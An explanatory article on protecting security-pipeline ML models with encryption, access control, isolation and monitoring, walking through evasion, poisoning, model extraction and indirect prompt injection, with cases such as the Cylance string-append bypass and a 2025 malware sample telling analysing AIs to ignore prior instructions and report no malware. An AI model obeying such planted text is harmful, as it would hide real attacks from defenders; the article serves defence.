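# Layered protection of machine-learning models in security systems: encryption, access control, monitoring and container isolation

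## The parts of an AI security pipeline and the idea of layered defence

A security pipeline is the chain of programs and people that an organisation uses to detect and respond to attacks on its computers. It starts with sensors that collect files and records of activity, continues through data processing and machine-learning models, and ends in alerts and automatic responses. It also includes the loop that retrains the models. Organisations use these models to detect malicious software (malware), intrusions and phishing, and increasingly to sort alerts and act on them. Attackers can steal the models, tamper with them, mislead them or use them as a way into the network, so organisations usually protect them with several measures at once, chiefly encryption, access control, isolation and monitoring.

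Organisations automate this work in large part because of the volume of alerts. Many run a security operations centre, a team of analysts who review alerts. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), these teams process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Estimates of the share that are false alarms vary widely. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on language-model agents for sorting alerts, cites figures near 99% from academic work and 40–45% from industry reports.

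The example from here on is an invented organisation with 2,000 computers. Its models score one million files and log events a day. A log event is one entry in a computer's record of what happened on it, such as a login. A malware classifier scores the files, and the organisation retrains it every week on its analysts' labels. A language-model assistant summarises alerts for the analysts and can request that a computer be disconnected from the network.

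### From a suspicious file to a retrained model

Suppose an employee opens an email attachment that writes a Windows program to the disk. A sensor on that computer detects the new file and sends it to the central service, along with the user's name, the time and the program that created it.

The classifier takes a fixed-length list of numbers as input, so a feature extractor first converts the file into one. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), which presents a public dataset covering 3.2 million files, describes a typical extractor. It records the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, fields from the file's headers, details of any digital signature, and the presence of 76 strings or patterns that may hint at what the program does. Another 88 features count errors and warnings that arise while the extractor parses the file, because many malicious files do not parse correctly,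 especially those that their makers packed or altered after compiling. The extractor produces 2,568 numbers in total, without running the program.

The model service, the running program that loads the model and answers requests, turns those numbers into a score. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) write the score as f(x), a value between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that file x is malware. The service flags the file if f(x) > τ, where τ is a threshold that the organisation sets. Lowering τ catches more malware but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that the detector flags. Minnei and colleagues test their detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the example's million daily items would produce about 10,000 false alarms on a day with no attack. A working system needs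 a much lower rate, which requires a higher τ and means that the detector misses more malware.

Our file scores above the threshold and triggers an alert. The assistant searches the logs for related activity and writes a summary. An analyst reads it and decides what to do. If the file looks dangerous, a separate response service quarantines it or disconnects the computer. In some clear-cut cases, the organisation lets the response service act before an analyst reviews the alert.

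The analyst's verdict then becomes a label, "malicious" or "harmless", and goes into the next week's training data. This step matters because malware changes. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites evidence that developers often submit early versions of their malware to public scanning tools and modify the code until nothing detects it. Such changes produce drift, a shift in a model's inputs or outputs compared with a reference period. Minnei and colleagues measured the effect on 1.5 million Windows files from two releases of an older dataset. A detector that they trained on the first month and never updated caught an average of 56.6% of later malware at a 1% false-positive rate. The same detector caught 86.7% when they retrained it monthly with every label. The join between the two releases adds an artificial jump to the data, but retraining also helped on Android apps, though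 the gap was smaller (71.9% against 83.1% for the same type of model).

Analysts cannot label every new file, and they don't need to. When Minnei and colleagues used human labels for only the 10% of new Windows files that the detector was least certain about, its detection rate was 85.5%. When they used the detector's own confident predictions as labels instead, with no human labels, the rate never exceeded 52.3%, which was worse than not updating the detector at all. The detector therefore depends on the human labels, and an attacker who can influence them can change how it behaves.

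Labels can also be wrong at first for innocent reasons. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, detected on first submission. In a second scan at least 30 days later, enough products flagged the files for them to be considered malicious. A classifier retrained weekly on the first verdicts would have learned to treat those files as harmless.

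### Classifiers, anomaly detectors and assistants

The malware classifier learns from labelled examples of malware and harmless software, so the quality of those labels limits its accuracy. An anomaly detector needs few labels or none. It learns what is usual on the network and scores events by how far they depart from it, which suits the log events in the example. An accountant's computer that contacts 300 other machines at three in the morning would score high even if no analyst had ever labelled such a case. But most unusual events are harmless, and *CORTEX* describes pipelines built on rules and anomaly detectors as lacking context and prone to flooding operators with noise.

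A language-model assistant takes in text and produces text or a request to another program. It is too slow to score every event. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) reports that existing systems have a delay of three to five seconds per alert. At that speed, a single assistant processing a million events a day one at a time would need at least 34 days for each day's data. Assistants therefore work on what the other models have already flagged.

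How much they decide there varies. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a field study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one organisation sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The largest categories were understanding commands (31%) and writing or editing text (22%), which is clerical help. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an assistant with a larger role, gathering evidence for alerts in a working operations centre. Its use was still voluntary, and the researchers told analysts to treat the output as decision support. The assistant in our example can also request that a computer be disconnected, which changes what an attacker can gain by misleading it.

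### What the organisation stands to lose

Security engineers commonly sort damage into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the example, a loss of confidentiality could mean that someone copies the classifier's weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. Malware developers already adjust their files by testing them against public scanners, and the thief can do the same in private with the copied model until a file scores below the threshold, without setting off an alert. A loss of confidentiality could also mean a leak of the logs, which show who works on which machine and which defences are running there.

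Integrity fails when someone changes the weights, the threshold or the labels. The classifier still returns scores, and its dashboard may look normal while one family of malware passes through. In *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells designers to ask how they would notice a spike in the model's error rate, and warns that they cannot rely on the model itself to reveal it.

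A loss of availability is easier to see. The model service stops responding, and the organisation must either let unscored files run or hold them and stop work. A loss of integrity can also cause a loss of availability. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes the case of a network traffic controller with a built-in intrusion-detection model. If someone corrupts the model, the whole network may go down. In the example, an attacker would get the same result by misleading the assistant into asking the organisation's own response service to disconnect healthy computers.

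All of this applies to some degree to any business that runs a model, but security models are harder to protect, first because they have to read input from attackers. A payroll system can refuse input from strangers, but a malware classifier has to accept attackers' files to be useful. Papernot points out that almost all learning algorithms rely on the assumption that a model will receive data like its training data, and attackers set out to break that assumption. The assistant also reads text that attackers can control. An attacker can write a sentence into a file name or a log field in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction (prompt injection).

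Security models also work with unusually sensitive data, because detection requires logs from across the organisation. Their verdicts trigger privileged actions that few other office models can take, such as disconnecting a computer from the network. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), treats protecting AI systems and using AI for cyber defence as separate focus areas. A security pipeline belongs in both, but a team that buys it as a defensive tool can easily forget that it also needs protection.

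### Defence in depth

Defence in depth is the use of several different protections so that the failure of one is not enough for an attacker to succeed. The NIST glossary defines *defense-in-depth* more broadly, as the use of people, operations and technology to establish "variable barriers across multiple layers" of an organisation.

The term "defence in depth" comes from the military. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian in *Defense in Depth*, French and German armies in the First World War built deep systems of connected trenches and strong points so that an enemy could not break through a single front line. Engineers at the Hanford plutonium reactors borrowed the idea in the 1940s and spoke of "lines of defense". The full phrase appears to have entered nuclear work in 1958, and in 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission applied it to civilian reactors.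 By June 2000, the US Department of Defense (2000) had issued a memorandum requiring a defence-in-depth strategy for all its information systems, with monitoring to detect, isolate and react to intrusions.

*Defense in Depth*, an undated paper from the US National Security Agency, argues for layered defence in computing because even the best security products have weaknesses and an adversary will eventually find one. It recommends placing several mechanisms between the adversary and the target, each presenting a different obstacle and including some means of detection as well as protection.

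The hard part of that advice is making the layers different, and nuclear engineers have spelled out what this requires. *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) separates three properties, using the pumps that cool a reactor as an example. Redundancy means having more than one pump. Independence means that the pumps have separate pipes and stand in separate rooms. Diversity means that one runs on a motor and another on steam. Two copies of the example's malware classifier would be redundant but neither independent nor diverse, since one corrupted batch of labels would spoil both. A stolen administrator credential could do more damage by opening several different layers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The comparison with reactors also makes layered computer security look a little stronger than it is, because pumps mostly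 fail by accident, while attackers, as Papernot notes, will always choose the strategy that benefits them most.

Protections can add depth in different ways. Some block attackers in sequence, so an attacker has to get past each one in turn. Others limit how far the damage spreads if a break-in succeeds. Still others detect attacks without stopping them, and help only if a person or program reacts in time.

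Four layers provide most of the protection in a security pipeline. Encryption makes data and weights unreadable to anyone without the key. Access control determines which people and programs may use, read or change each part of the pipeline. Container isolation restricts what each model service can see of its machine, so an intruder who takes over the service can reach less of the rest of the system. Monitoring records what the services do and raises an alarm when they behave in ways the organisation doesn't expect. Encryption and access control mainly block attacks, isolation mainly limits the damage, and monitoring detects attacks.

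A layer helps only against attacks that pass through it, so the number of layers is a poor measure of a defence. For example, encrypting a classifier's weights on disk prevents someone who steals the disk from reading them. It doesn't protect against an attacker who emails the company a file crafted to mislead the classifier, because the service has already decrypted the weights to score the file.

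### Three design principles

Some of the best guidance on building the layers predates the use of machine learning in security. Papernot took design principles for secure computer systems from 1975 and asked what each would mean for a learned model. He was cautious about defence in depth, writing only that it "will likely also be relevant" where designers cannot easily establish which parts of a system to trust. He was more specific about three of the principles.

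Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Papernot suggests that a learning system could lose access to its training data once training ends, and that the party running a model need not be able to read the data the model scores. In the example, the scoring service has no reason to hold last year's labels, and the assistant can request a disconnection but has no credential to carry one out. Fixed rules outside the model can restrict it further, for instance by requiring an analyst's approval for any disconnections beyond five an hour. The NCSC recommends considering such controls but acknowledges that they may also limit the model's benefit. During a real outbreak on 200 machines, for example, the five-an-hour rule would slow the response.

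Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorised. For a model, this covers the predictions as well as the weights, since an attacker can learn a lot from predictions alone. Papernot extends the principle to the origin of data, because a defender who cannot verify the integrity of the training data is open to poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts data or labels to make the trained model misbehave. The weekly label file in the example is much easier to overlook than the weights, but it deserves the same checks.

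A system with fail-safe defaults denies requests unless it has a reason to allow them. Papernot's first example is a model that withholds low-confidence predictions. He concedes that attackers can adapt to the cut-off and can often manipulate the confidence score itself. There is also a difficulty specific to malware. When a detector withholds its verdict, the file must still either run or wait, and the organisation has to choose that default outside the model.

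In his second illustration, the defender retrains a candidate model on each new batch of data and compares its performance with the current model's on held-out examples. If the change is too large, the defender discards the candidate and the batch. An attacker must then introduce changes gradually, which takes longer. This check would fit the example's weekly cycle well, but it is in tension with the findings on drift, because new malware sometimes calls for a large change. If the check rejects too many legitimate updates, the organisation is left with an ageing detector, which in the Windows experiment missed more than four in ten malicious files.

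## Listing the attacks and matching them to layers

A threat model is a written account of what an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it and how they could get in. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to require a threat model from the main developer of any AI system they deploy. But the developer of a malware classifier doesn't know who can edit the buyer's labels or which computers the buyer's assistant can ask to have disconnected, so the buyer has to add those parts itself.

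### Assets, attackers and entry points

The organisation in our example has six assets: the logs, the labels, the weights, the encryption keys, the model service and the privilege to disconnect computers. For each one, the security team asks what an attacker would gain by reading, changing or disabling it. The labels are hardly secret, so the danger is tampering. The keys matter mainly for secrecy, since anyone who obtains a key can read whatever it protects. The privilege to disconnect computers does harm only when someone misuses it.

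*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) lists questions for each stage of a model's life. They include whether the training data came from trustworthy sources, whether authorised people labelled it, how the deployed model gets its input, and whether its outputs stay confidential. A malware classifier's training data can't all come from trustworthy sources, because it has to include files that attackers made.

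When choosing layers, what each attacker can reach is more useful to know than the motives Breier and colleagues also list, which range from money and espionage to revenge and fame. An outsider who can only submit files can email an attachment and see whether it worked, but normally sees no scores. If a vendor sells the classifier to anyone, an attacker can buy it, send it chosen files and read the answers, or take the product apart if it runs on the customer's own computer. An insider may be an analyst who writes labels or an engineer who can edit the training code. An intruder already in the network controls an employee's account or computer, and can create log entries that the assistant will read and search for keys and credentials.

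The entry points are therefore email and other channels for incoming files, the query interface, the queue where analysts record labels, the storage for models and data, third-party software libraries, and administrators' accounts. Each line of the threat model links an attacker, an entry point and an asset. One line might read: "An intruder writes text into a log field, and the assistant reads it and sends a request to disconnect healthy computers."

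### Evasion, poisoning, extraction and prompt injection

The standard vocabulary for these attacks comes from NIST. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the agency's latest final taxonomy, classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Each attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, so that other documents can refer to it precisely. For models that classify or predict, the attacker's capabilities include control over the training data, the model, its source code or the inputs it receives in use, and the ability to query it. The taxonomy also records whether the attacker controls the labels.

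In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Image researchers usually look for changes too small for a person to notice. Malware doesn't need to look unchanged, but it still has to run, and Vassilev and colleagues note that methods from image research often produce files or network traffic that could not exist. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can calculate which changes will help. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and has to search for those changes, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is less than 0.1% of a day's traffic in the example.

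Poisoning happens during training. An attacker may want to degrade the whole model, change how it classifies a few chosen files, or plant a backdoor that makes it misclassify any input containing a chosen pattern. The attacker doesn't always need access to the labels. Anyone can submit files to a threat intelligence platform, where antivirus signatures supply the labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe malware classification as a realistic setting for such "clean-label" attacks. They cite successful clean-label backdoors against several types of malware classifier and report that some standard methods for cleaning training data failed to stop them.

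Model extraction means learning about a model's structure or weights by querying it. The attacker usually gets a model that performs similarly rather than an exact copy. That is often enough to prepare evasive files in private, as the attacker could with stolen weights.

The taxonomy distinguishes direct attacks on language models, in which the attacker types the prompt, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places text in something the model reads. The assistant in our example faces mainly the indirect kind. Researchers have used indirect injection to make models write false summaries, leak private data and stop using particular tools. The risk grows when the model is part of an agent, a program that repeatedly prompts a model and acts on its output, such as by calling other software. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that no current defence stops every technique, and suggest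 that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted input.

NIST released a draft of the next edition, under the same title, on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December (Hamin et al., 2026). According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems and gives them their own index. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", the term that a US executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use. Until NIST finishes the new edition, the 2025 identifiers are the stable ones to cite.

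### Three cases

In July 2019, two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that they could get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that uses a neural network to classify programs. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they found that the product's model relied heavily on strings, the readable text inside a file, and had a strong bias towards one game. Appending selected strings to a malicious file changed its score enough for the file to avoid detection. This worked on all the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

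BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, disputed that the bypass was "universal", saying the technique defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Three days after the disclosure, it said it had fixed its cloud scoring. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) is closer to the researchers' account, stating that simple changes worked on most known-malicious files. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge the model or the whole product. Either way, the researchers did not need to steal a key, break into a server or change the model.

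In the second case, also from 2019, Proofpoint's email protection product leaked its scores by putting them in email headers, the technical lines that travel with each message. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database, anyone who collected enough of these scores could build a copycat model, study it and write emails that would score better. The researchers who found the flaw did this and used what they learned against the real system. The attack combined extraction with evasion, and the extraction required no access to the model service beyond the leaked scores. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of only 3.7 out of 10. That seems low for a flaw that could help malicious emails get through, though the leaked scores did no damage by themselves.

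Vassilev and colleagues classify both cases as demonstrations by researchers that did not lead to attacks in the wild. Their examples from real attackers are cruder. One study examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without any of the optimisation methods common in research. The sample leaves out pages that the detector confidently misjudged, so it can't be used to estimate how often evasion succeeds. In a reported case of poisoning, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, causing VirusTotal to misclassify that family.

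The third case involves a language model. In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a malware sample to VirusTotal containing a message that told any AI system analysing it to ignore its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports the security firm's test of the code on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the message and carried on with the analysis. The case is good evidence that malware authors have thought of the idea, but the malware looked like a half-finished experiment, so the test is weak evidence about how a careful attempt would fare. Check Point Research expects more and better attempts, and points out that some analysis assistants already have permission to run commands.

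### Which layer acts on which attack

The table below applies the four layers to the example organisation. "Blocks" means the attack fails unless the attacker first defeats that layer. "Limits" means the attack can still succeed but does less damage or takes more effort. "Detects" means the layer produces a warning that someone can act on. Encryption here includes digital signatures, which reveal whether anyone has changed a file. The entries assume that each layer is well configured, and are judgements based on how the layers work, not measurements.

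| Attack path | Encryption | Access control | Container isolation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes a disk that holds the weights | blocks | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| An intruder with an ordinary employee's account tries to copy the stored weights | blocks | blocks | no effect | detects |
| The same intruder tries to change the stored weights or labels | detects | blocks | no effect | detects |
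| A dishonest analyst mislabels files | no effect | limits | no effect | detects |
| An outsider plants training samples that make the classifier worse overall | no effect | no effect | no effect | detects |
| An outsider plants training samples that hide one malware family | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| A customer copies the classifier through many queries | no effect | limits | no effect | detects |
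| An outsider emails a well-made evasive file | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| A file exploits a bug in the feature extractor and takes over the model service | no effect | limits | limits | detects |
| Text in a log makes the assistant request many disconnections | no effect | limits | no effect | detects |
| Text in a log makes the assistant describe a real attack as harmless | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
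| Someone floods the model service with requests | no effect | limits | limits | detects |
| An intruder with a stolen administrator credential replaces the model | no effect | limits | no effect | detects |

Encryption has no effect on ten of the 13 paths, because in most of them the attacker works through a service or person that already has the key. Monitoring covers nine paths but only detects attacks, and it can miss extraction entirely if the attacker collects answers elsewhere, as the researchers did with Proofpoint's headers. The last row is the common-cause failure from the discussion of layered defence. Access control can limit the damage in that case if the organisation requires a second person to approve a new model, and monitoring helps only if the stolen credential can't also switch off the logs.

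### Attacks that pass through all four layers

In the three rows that contain only "no effect", the attacker uses the pipeline as its designers intended and does not need to bypass any permissions. The classifier is supposed to accept files from strangers, the training data is supposed to include new malware, and the assistant is supposed to read the logs.

An evasive malware file can pass through all four layers even when each works as intended. It arrives as an email attachment, and the sensor sends it over an encrypted connection to an authorised service, which scores it inside a properly isolated container. The score falls just below the threshold τ, so the monitoring system records a normal prediction and the malware runs.

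One might hope that better monitoring would recognise such files from their inputs. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that makes this unlikely as a general solution: detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a classifier that resists them. The organisation therefore has to work on the model itself. The taxonomy identifies three approaches that have held up better than the rest:

- Adversarial training adds evasive examples, correctly labelled, to the training data. It is expensive and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.
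- Randomised smoothing takes the most likely verdict over many noisy versions of the input. It can guarantee the verdict against changes up to a certain mathematical size.
- Formal verification proves properties of the network directly, but scales poorly to large models.

None of these is a complete answer for malware. A guarantee that covers only small changes offers little protection against someone who can append as many strings to a file as they like, as in the Cylance case. Proposed defences also have a poor record. One group of researchers defeated 13 of them with attacks designed for each one. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

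So the organisation needs a second detection method that relies on different evidence. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a file made to fool one model also fools others trained for the same task. A second classifier that reads the same strings and headers might therefore fail on the same file. A detector that monitors what programs do after they start would be a better complement. If the program begins encrypting hundreds of documents, added text from a game won't disguise that. But the program is already running by then, and some documents may be lost.

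Poisoning that harms the whole model usually shows up in ordinary measures of accuracy. Poisoning aimed at one malware family is harder to see, because a classifier that misses only that family can keep almost the same average accuracy. The team can test each important family separately, using samples that never came through the public channel, but this would catch the problem only for families it already knows. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and suggest that developers restrict access to the training data, check its contents and keep records of its origin. Records of origin help little with files from strangers, however, because even perfect records would only confirm that strangers sent them.

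A filter may catch clumsy text meant to mislead the assistant, like the message in the 2025 sample, but the monitoring system will detect nothing unusual in a false summary that reads normally. The organisation can reduce the harm by never letting the assistant close an alert by itself and by having analysts check the original logs for some of the alerts it labels harmless. Vassilev and colleagues also suggest using several language models with different permissions, or letting a model reach untrustworthy data only through a narrow, well-defined interface.

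### The official control lists

Two official documents help turn a threat model into a list of protections. The NSA and its partners wrote theirs for organisations that run externally developed AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat and the value are high. It does not cover organisations that only use an AI system someone else runs. NIST (2026) is a more formal document, an annotated outline from January that covers predictive AI, which includes malware classifiers. The outline is an early version of an overlay, a selection of controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, adapted to a particular use.

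| Protection | NSA and partners | NIST outline |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | encrypt stored weights, outputs and logs; keep the keys in a dedicated hardware device | SC-28, protection of information at rest (named only) |
| Integrity checks | signatures and checksums for models and other files | SI-07, software, firmware and information integrity (named only) |
| Access control | permissions by role or, preferably, by a wider set of attributes; two-person control over weights | AC-06, least privilege (explained) |
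| Isolation | hardened containers or virtual machines; separate storage for weights | SC-39, process isolation (named only) |
| Monitoring | log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors; watch for drift and repetitive inputs | SI-04, system monitoring (named only), and SI-04(02), real-time analysis (explained) |

The NSA guidance is easier to act on today. It also goes beyond the four layers, advising organizations to test models against adversarial inputs after every modification, prepare to roll back to an earlier version and hire outside experts to attack the system before deployment. It warns that skilled attackers combine several methods and that these combinations "can more effectively penetrate layered defenses". But it lists many practices without linking each one to the attacks it addresses, so a reader can't easily tell which attacks remain uncovered.

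NIST's outline makes that link, though so far only for 11 example controls. It lists nearly 50 more by name alone. It links evasion (NISTAML.022) to four controls: analysing the impact of changes, modelling threats, setting quality standards for models and reusing information about past threats. All four concern how people plan, build and test the system. None is encryption, access control or isolation, which fits the blank row in the attack table. According to the explanation of SI-04(02), automated monitoring can identify evasion and poisoning attempts, but NIST links that control only to model extraction.

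Other parts of the outline need work. It links a control against denial of service to model extraction but not to the energy-latency attack, in which inputs make a model run slowly or use more energy. It proposes SI-10(05), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, and this suits a factory's sensors but not a malware classifier. Neither of its two use cases, predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, is a security pipeline, though the second does involve documents from strangers. The outline also assumes that the organisation already has NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems, so a small company can't treat it as a complete list.

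NIST planned to publish the first drafts of the overlays by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended on 30 June, and to finish the series in 2027. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, record that NIST presented the project at a workshop in January, where participants also raised the need for a consistent taxonomy. On 20 October 2026 the project changed its name from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS, under the same executive order that introduced "SI". After that update, its page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered the January outline and no full public draft. Older documents use the old name for the same work. A team protecting a malware classifier can use the outline as a model for mapping controls to attacks, while the planned volume on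 agents will be more relevant to an assistant that can request disconnections.

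## Encrypting and signing stored and transmitted data and models

NIST's outline lists protecting stored information and checking file integrity, but explains neither. Encryption is used for the first, and stops a thief from reading the classifier's weights. A digital signature is used for the second, and lets the model service check that the weights came from the organisation's own training system. The organisation in the example needs both for every weekly release.

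### Authenticated encryption

Authenticated encryption hides data and reveals whether someone has altered it, which encryption alone doesn't always do. A common choice is AES-256-GCM, which uses the AES cipher with a 256-bit key in Galois/Counter Mode, a standard from NIST (2007).

CryptoSys' software manual page *AES-GCM authenticated encryption* lists four inputs: the secret key, a nonce (a number used only once), the data to encrypt, and optional additional data that stays readable but that nobody can change without detection. For the classifier, the additional data might be "malware classifier, release 49". The outputs are the ciphertext, which is exactly as long as the original data, and a short authentication tag, usually 16 bytes.

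AES turns the key, the nonce and a counter into a stream of random-looking bits. The program encrypts the data by combining it with this stream using exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. It then computes the tag from the ciphertext, the additional data and a secret number H derived from the key, and masks the result with a value that depends on the nonce. To decrypt, the model service first recomputes the tag. If even one bit of the file has changed, the tags will almost certainly differ, and the service must discard the file.

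GCM can encrypt at most about 69 GB in one message, which is too little for some language models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a version of Llama 3.1 that takes up 131 GB. A program has to encrypt such a model in pieces, each with its own nonce, and include each piece's position and the total number of pieces in the additional authenticated data. Otherwise an attacker could reorder the pieces or remove one without being detected.

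A nonce must never repeat under one key. If two files P₁ and P₂ share a key and a nonce, they are encrypted with the same stream S, giving ciphertexts P₁ ⊕ S and P₂ ⊕ S. XORing these cancels S and leaves P₁ ⊕ P₂. Anyone who knows or can guess one file can read the other, and log entries are easy to guess. The masks on the two tags cancel in the same way, leaving an equation for H with few solutions. With H, an attacker can forge tags and alter encrypted files unnoticed.

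NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) describes this as a potential compromise of the "authentication subkey" (H). In NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-38D* (2021), the NSA warns that an adversary can learn "the key", which overstates the damage because H doesn't reveal the encryption key. The NSA also cites Visa as a major company caught reusing nonces.

Many programs choose nonces at random, usually 96 bits long. NIST limits this method to 2³² (about 4.3 billion) encryptions per key, at which point the chance that any two nonces match is about 1 in 8.6 billion. If the example organisation encrypted each of its million daily items separately under one key, it would reach the limit in just under 12 years. Larger services reach it much sooner, and participants at two NIST workshops called the limit a significant problem. NIST has asked for views on two remedies, a cipher with larger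 blocks and an approved way of deriving fresh keys and nonces. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also limits the total data encrypted under one key, and tells customers to change keys when they reach either limit.

A simple counter avoids repeating nonces by chance, but if an administrator restores a virtual machine from a snapshot, the counter may restart at an old value and reuse nonces under the same key.

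### A separate key for each model release

Encrypting the classifier replaces the problem of protecting a large file with the problem of protecting a 32-byte key. Envelope encryption solves the second problem with another key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request without revealing them. Each weekly release then works as follows:

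1. The release system generates a random data key and encrypts the model with it.
2. It sends the data key to the HSM, which encrypts ("wraps") it with the master key and returns the result.
3. The release system stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted model and erases the plain data key.
4. When the model service starts, it proves its identity to the HSM and sends the wrapped key. If the access rules approve this service for this release, the HSM returns the plain data key over an encrypted connection.
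5. The service decrypts the model in memory, checks the tag and erases the data key.

Someone who copies the storage gets the encrypted model and its wrapped key but can't use either without the HSM. This follows the NSA's advice that nobody should be able to reach both the keys and the encrypted model in the same place. Each release has its own data key, so a leaked data key exposes only one release.

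Envelope encryption also makes the master key easy to replace. Suppose the organisation replaces it once a year and has stored 52 classifier releases and one 131 GB language model. The HSM unwraps the 53 data keys, 1,696 bytes in total, with the old master key and wraps them again with the new one. The model files stay as they are. Without envelope encryption, the organisation would have to decrypt and re-encrypt every file.

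Rewrapping a data key under a new master key doesn't protect a release if an attacker already has the data key, or has both the old master key and a copy of the old wrapped key. The attacker can still read any copy of that release, so the organisation should encrypt the model again under a new data key and assume that the attacker has the old release.

Encryption takes little time. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review and test of model-theft research, encrypted a 1 MB file on a Pixel 6 phone in 0.05 seconds and decrypted it in 0.02. A model service normally needs to decrypt its model only when it starts. Dependence on the HSM is a bigger problem. If the HSM fails, no model service can restart, and if the master key is lost, everything it protects is lost too. The organisation therefore needs a second HSM and a protected backup of the master key.

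### Logs, labels and backups

Other data in the pipeline should be encrypted as well as the model weights. This data gives attackers different advantages, and encryption is not always its main protection.

| Data | What an attacker could do with it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | learn which accounts, computers and defences the organisation has | a new data key each day |
| Features | see which properties of files the classifier uses | the same protection as the raw files, including in caches kept for retraining |
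| Labels | change what the next model learns | encryption, plus a signature on each weekly batch |
| Prediction logs | build a copycat model from files and their scores | encryption, and no scores in anything that leaves the organisation |
| Backups | read old copies of all the above | keys in a separate place, and storage that nobody can alter |

NSA recommends backup storage that nobody can change, especially for logs, but it also recommends irretrievably deleting data and keys once a process no longer needs them. An organisation can do both by encrypting each day's logs with a separate key and backing up only the ciphertext. When the retention period ends, it destroys that day's key, which makes every copy of that day's logs unreadable. This works only if no copy of the key survives, so backups of the key store need an expiry date too.

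Analysts and detection programs must also still be able to read the logs, because encryption applied in the wrong place can hide an attack from the monitoring system.

### Connections between components

Encrypted storage doesn't protect data on its way from a sensor to the model service. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites, encrypts the connection, and the NSA recommends the latest version. Ordinary TLS verifies only the server's identity, but mutual TLS also verifies the client's, which matters here because the model service must be able to verify which sensor sent a file.

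When a sensor's program connects to another program, the two exchange temporary values and use them to compute a shared secret. Each then presents a certificate that ties its name to a public key, and uses the matching private key to sign a record of the exchange. Each program checks that an authority it trusts issued the other's certificate and that the certificate has the expected name. They then encrypt their messages with keys derived for this connection. In TLS 1.3, the nonce comes from a message counter, so it doesn't repeat under those keys.

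If the model service requires client certificates, a program that can reach it still needs a sensor's private key to send it invented log events. An intruder who takes over an employee's computer may get that key, so each of the 2,000 computers should have its own certificate, which the organisation can revoke without cutting off the rest. TLS protects data only as far as the end of the connection. If the connection ends at a load balancer (a program that distributes requests among several servers), the data may travel the rest of the way unencrypted.

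### Signing models

A valid GCM tag shows that whoever encrypted the file had the key. The model service needs that key to decrypt the model, so an intruder in the service could encrypt a different model and give it a valid tag. With digital signatures, the training system signs the model with a private key, and the model service verifies it with a public key that can't produce signatures.

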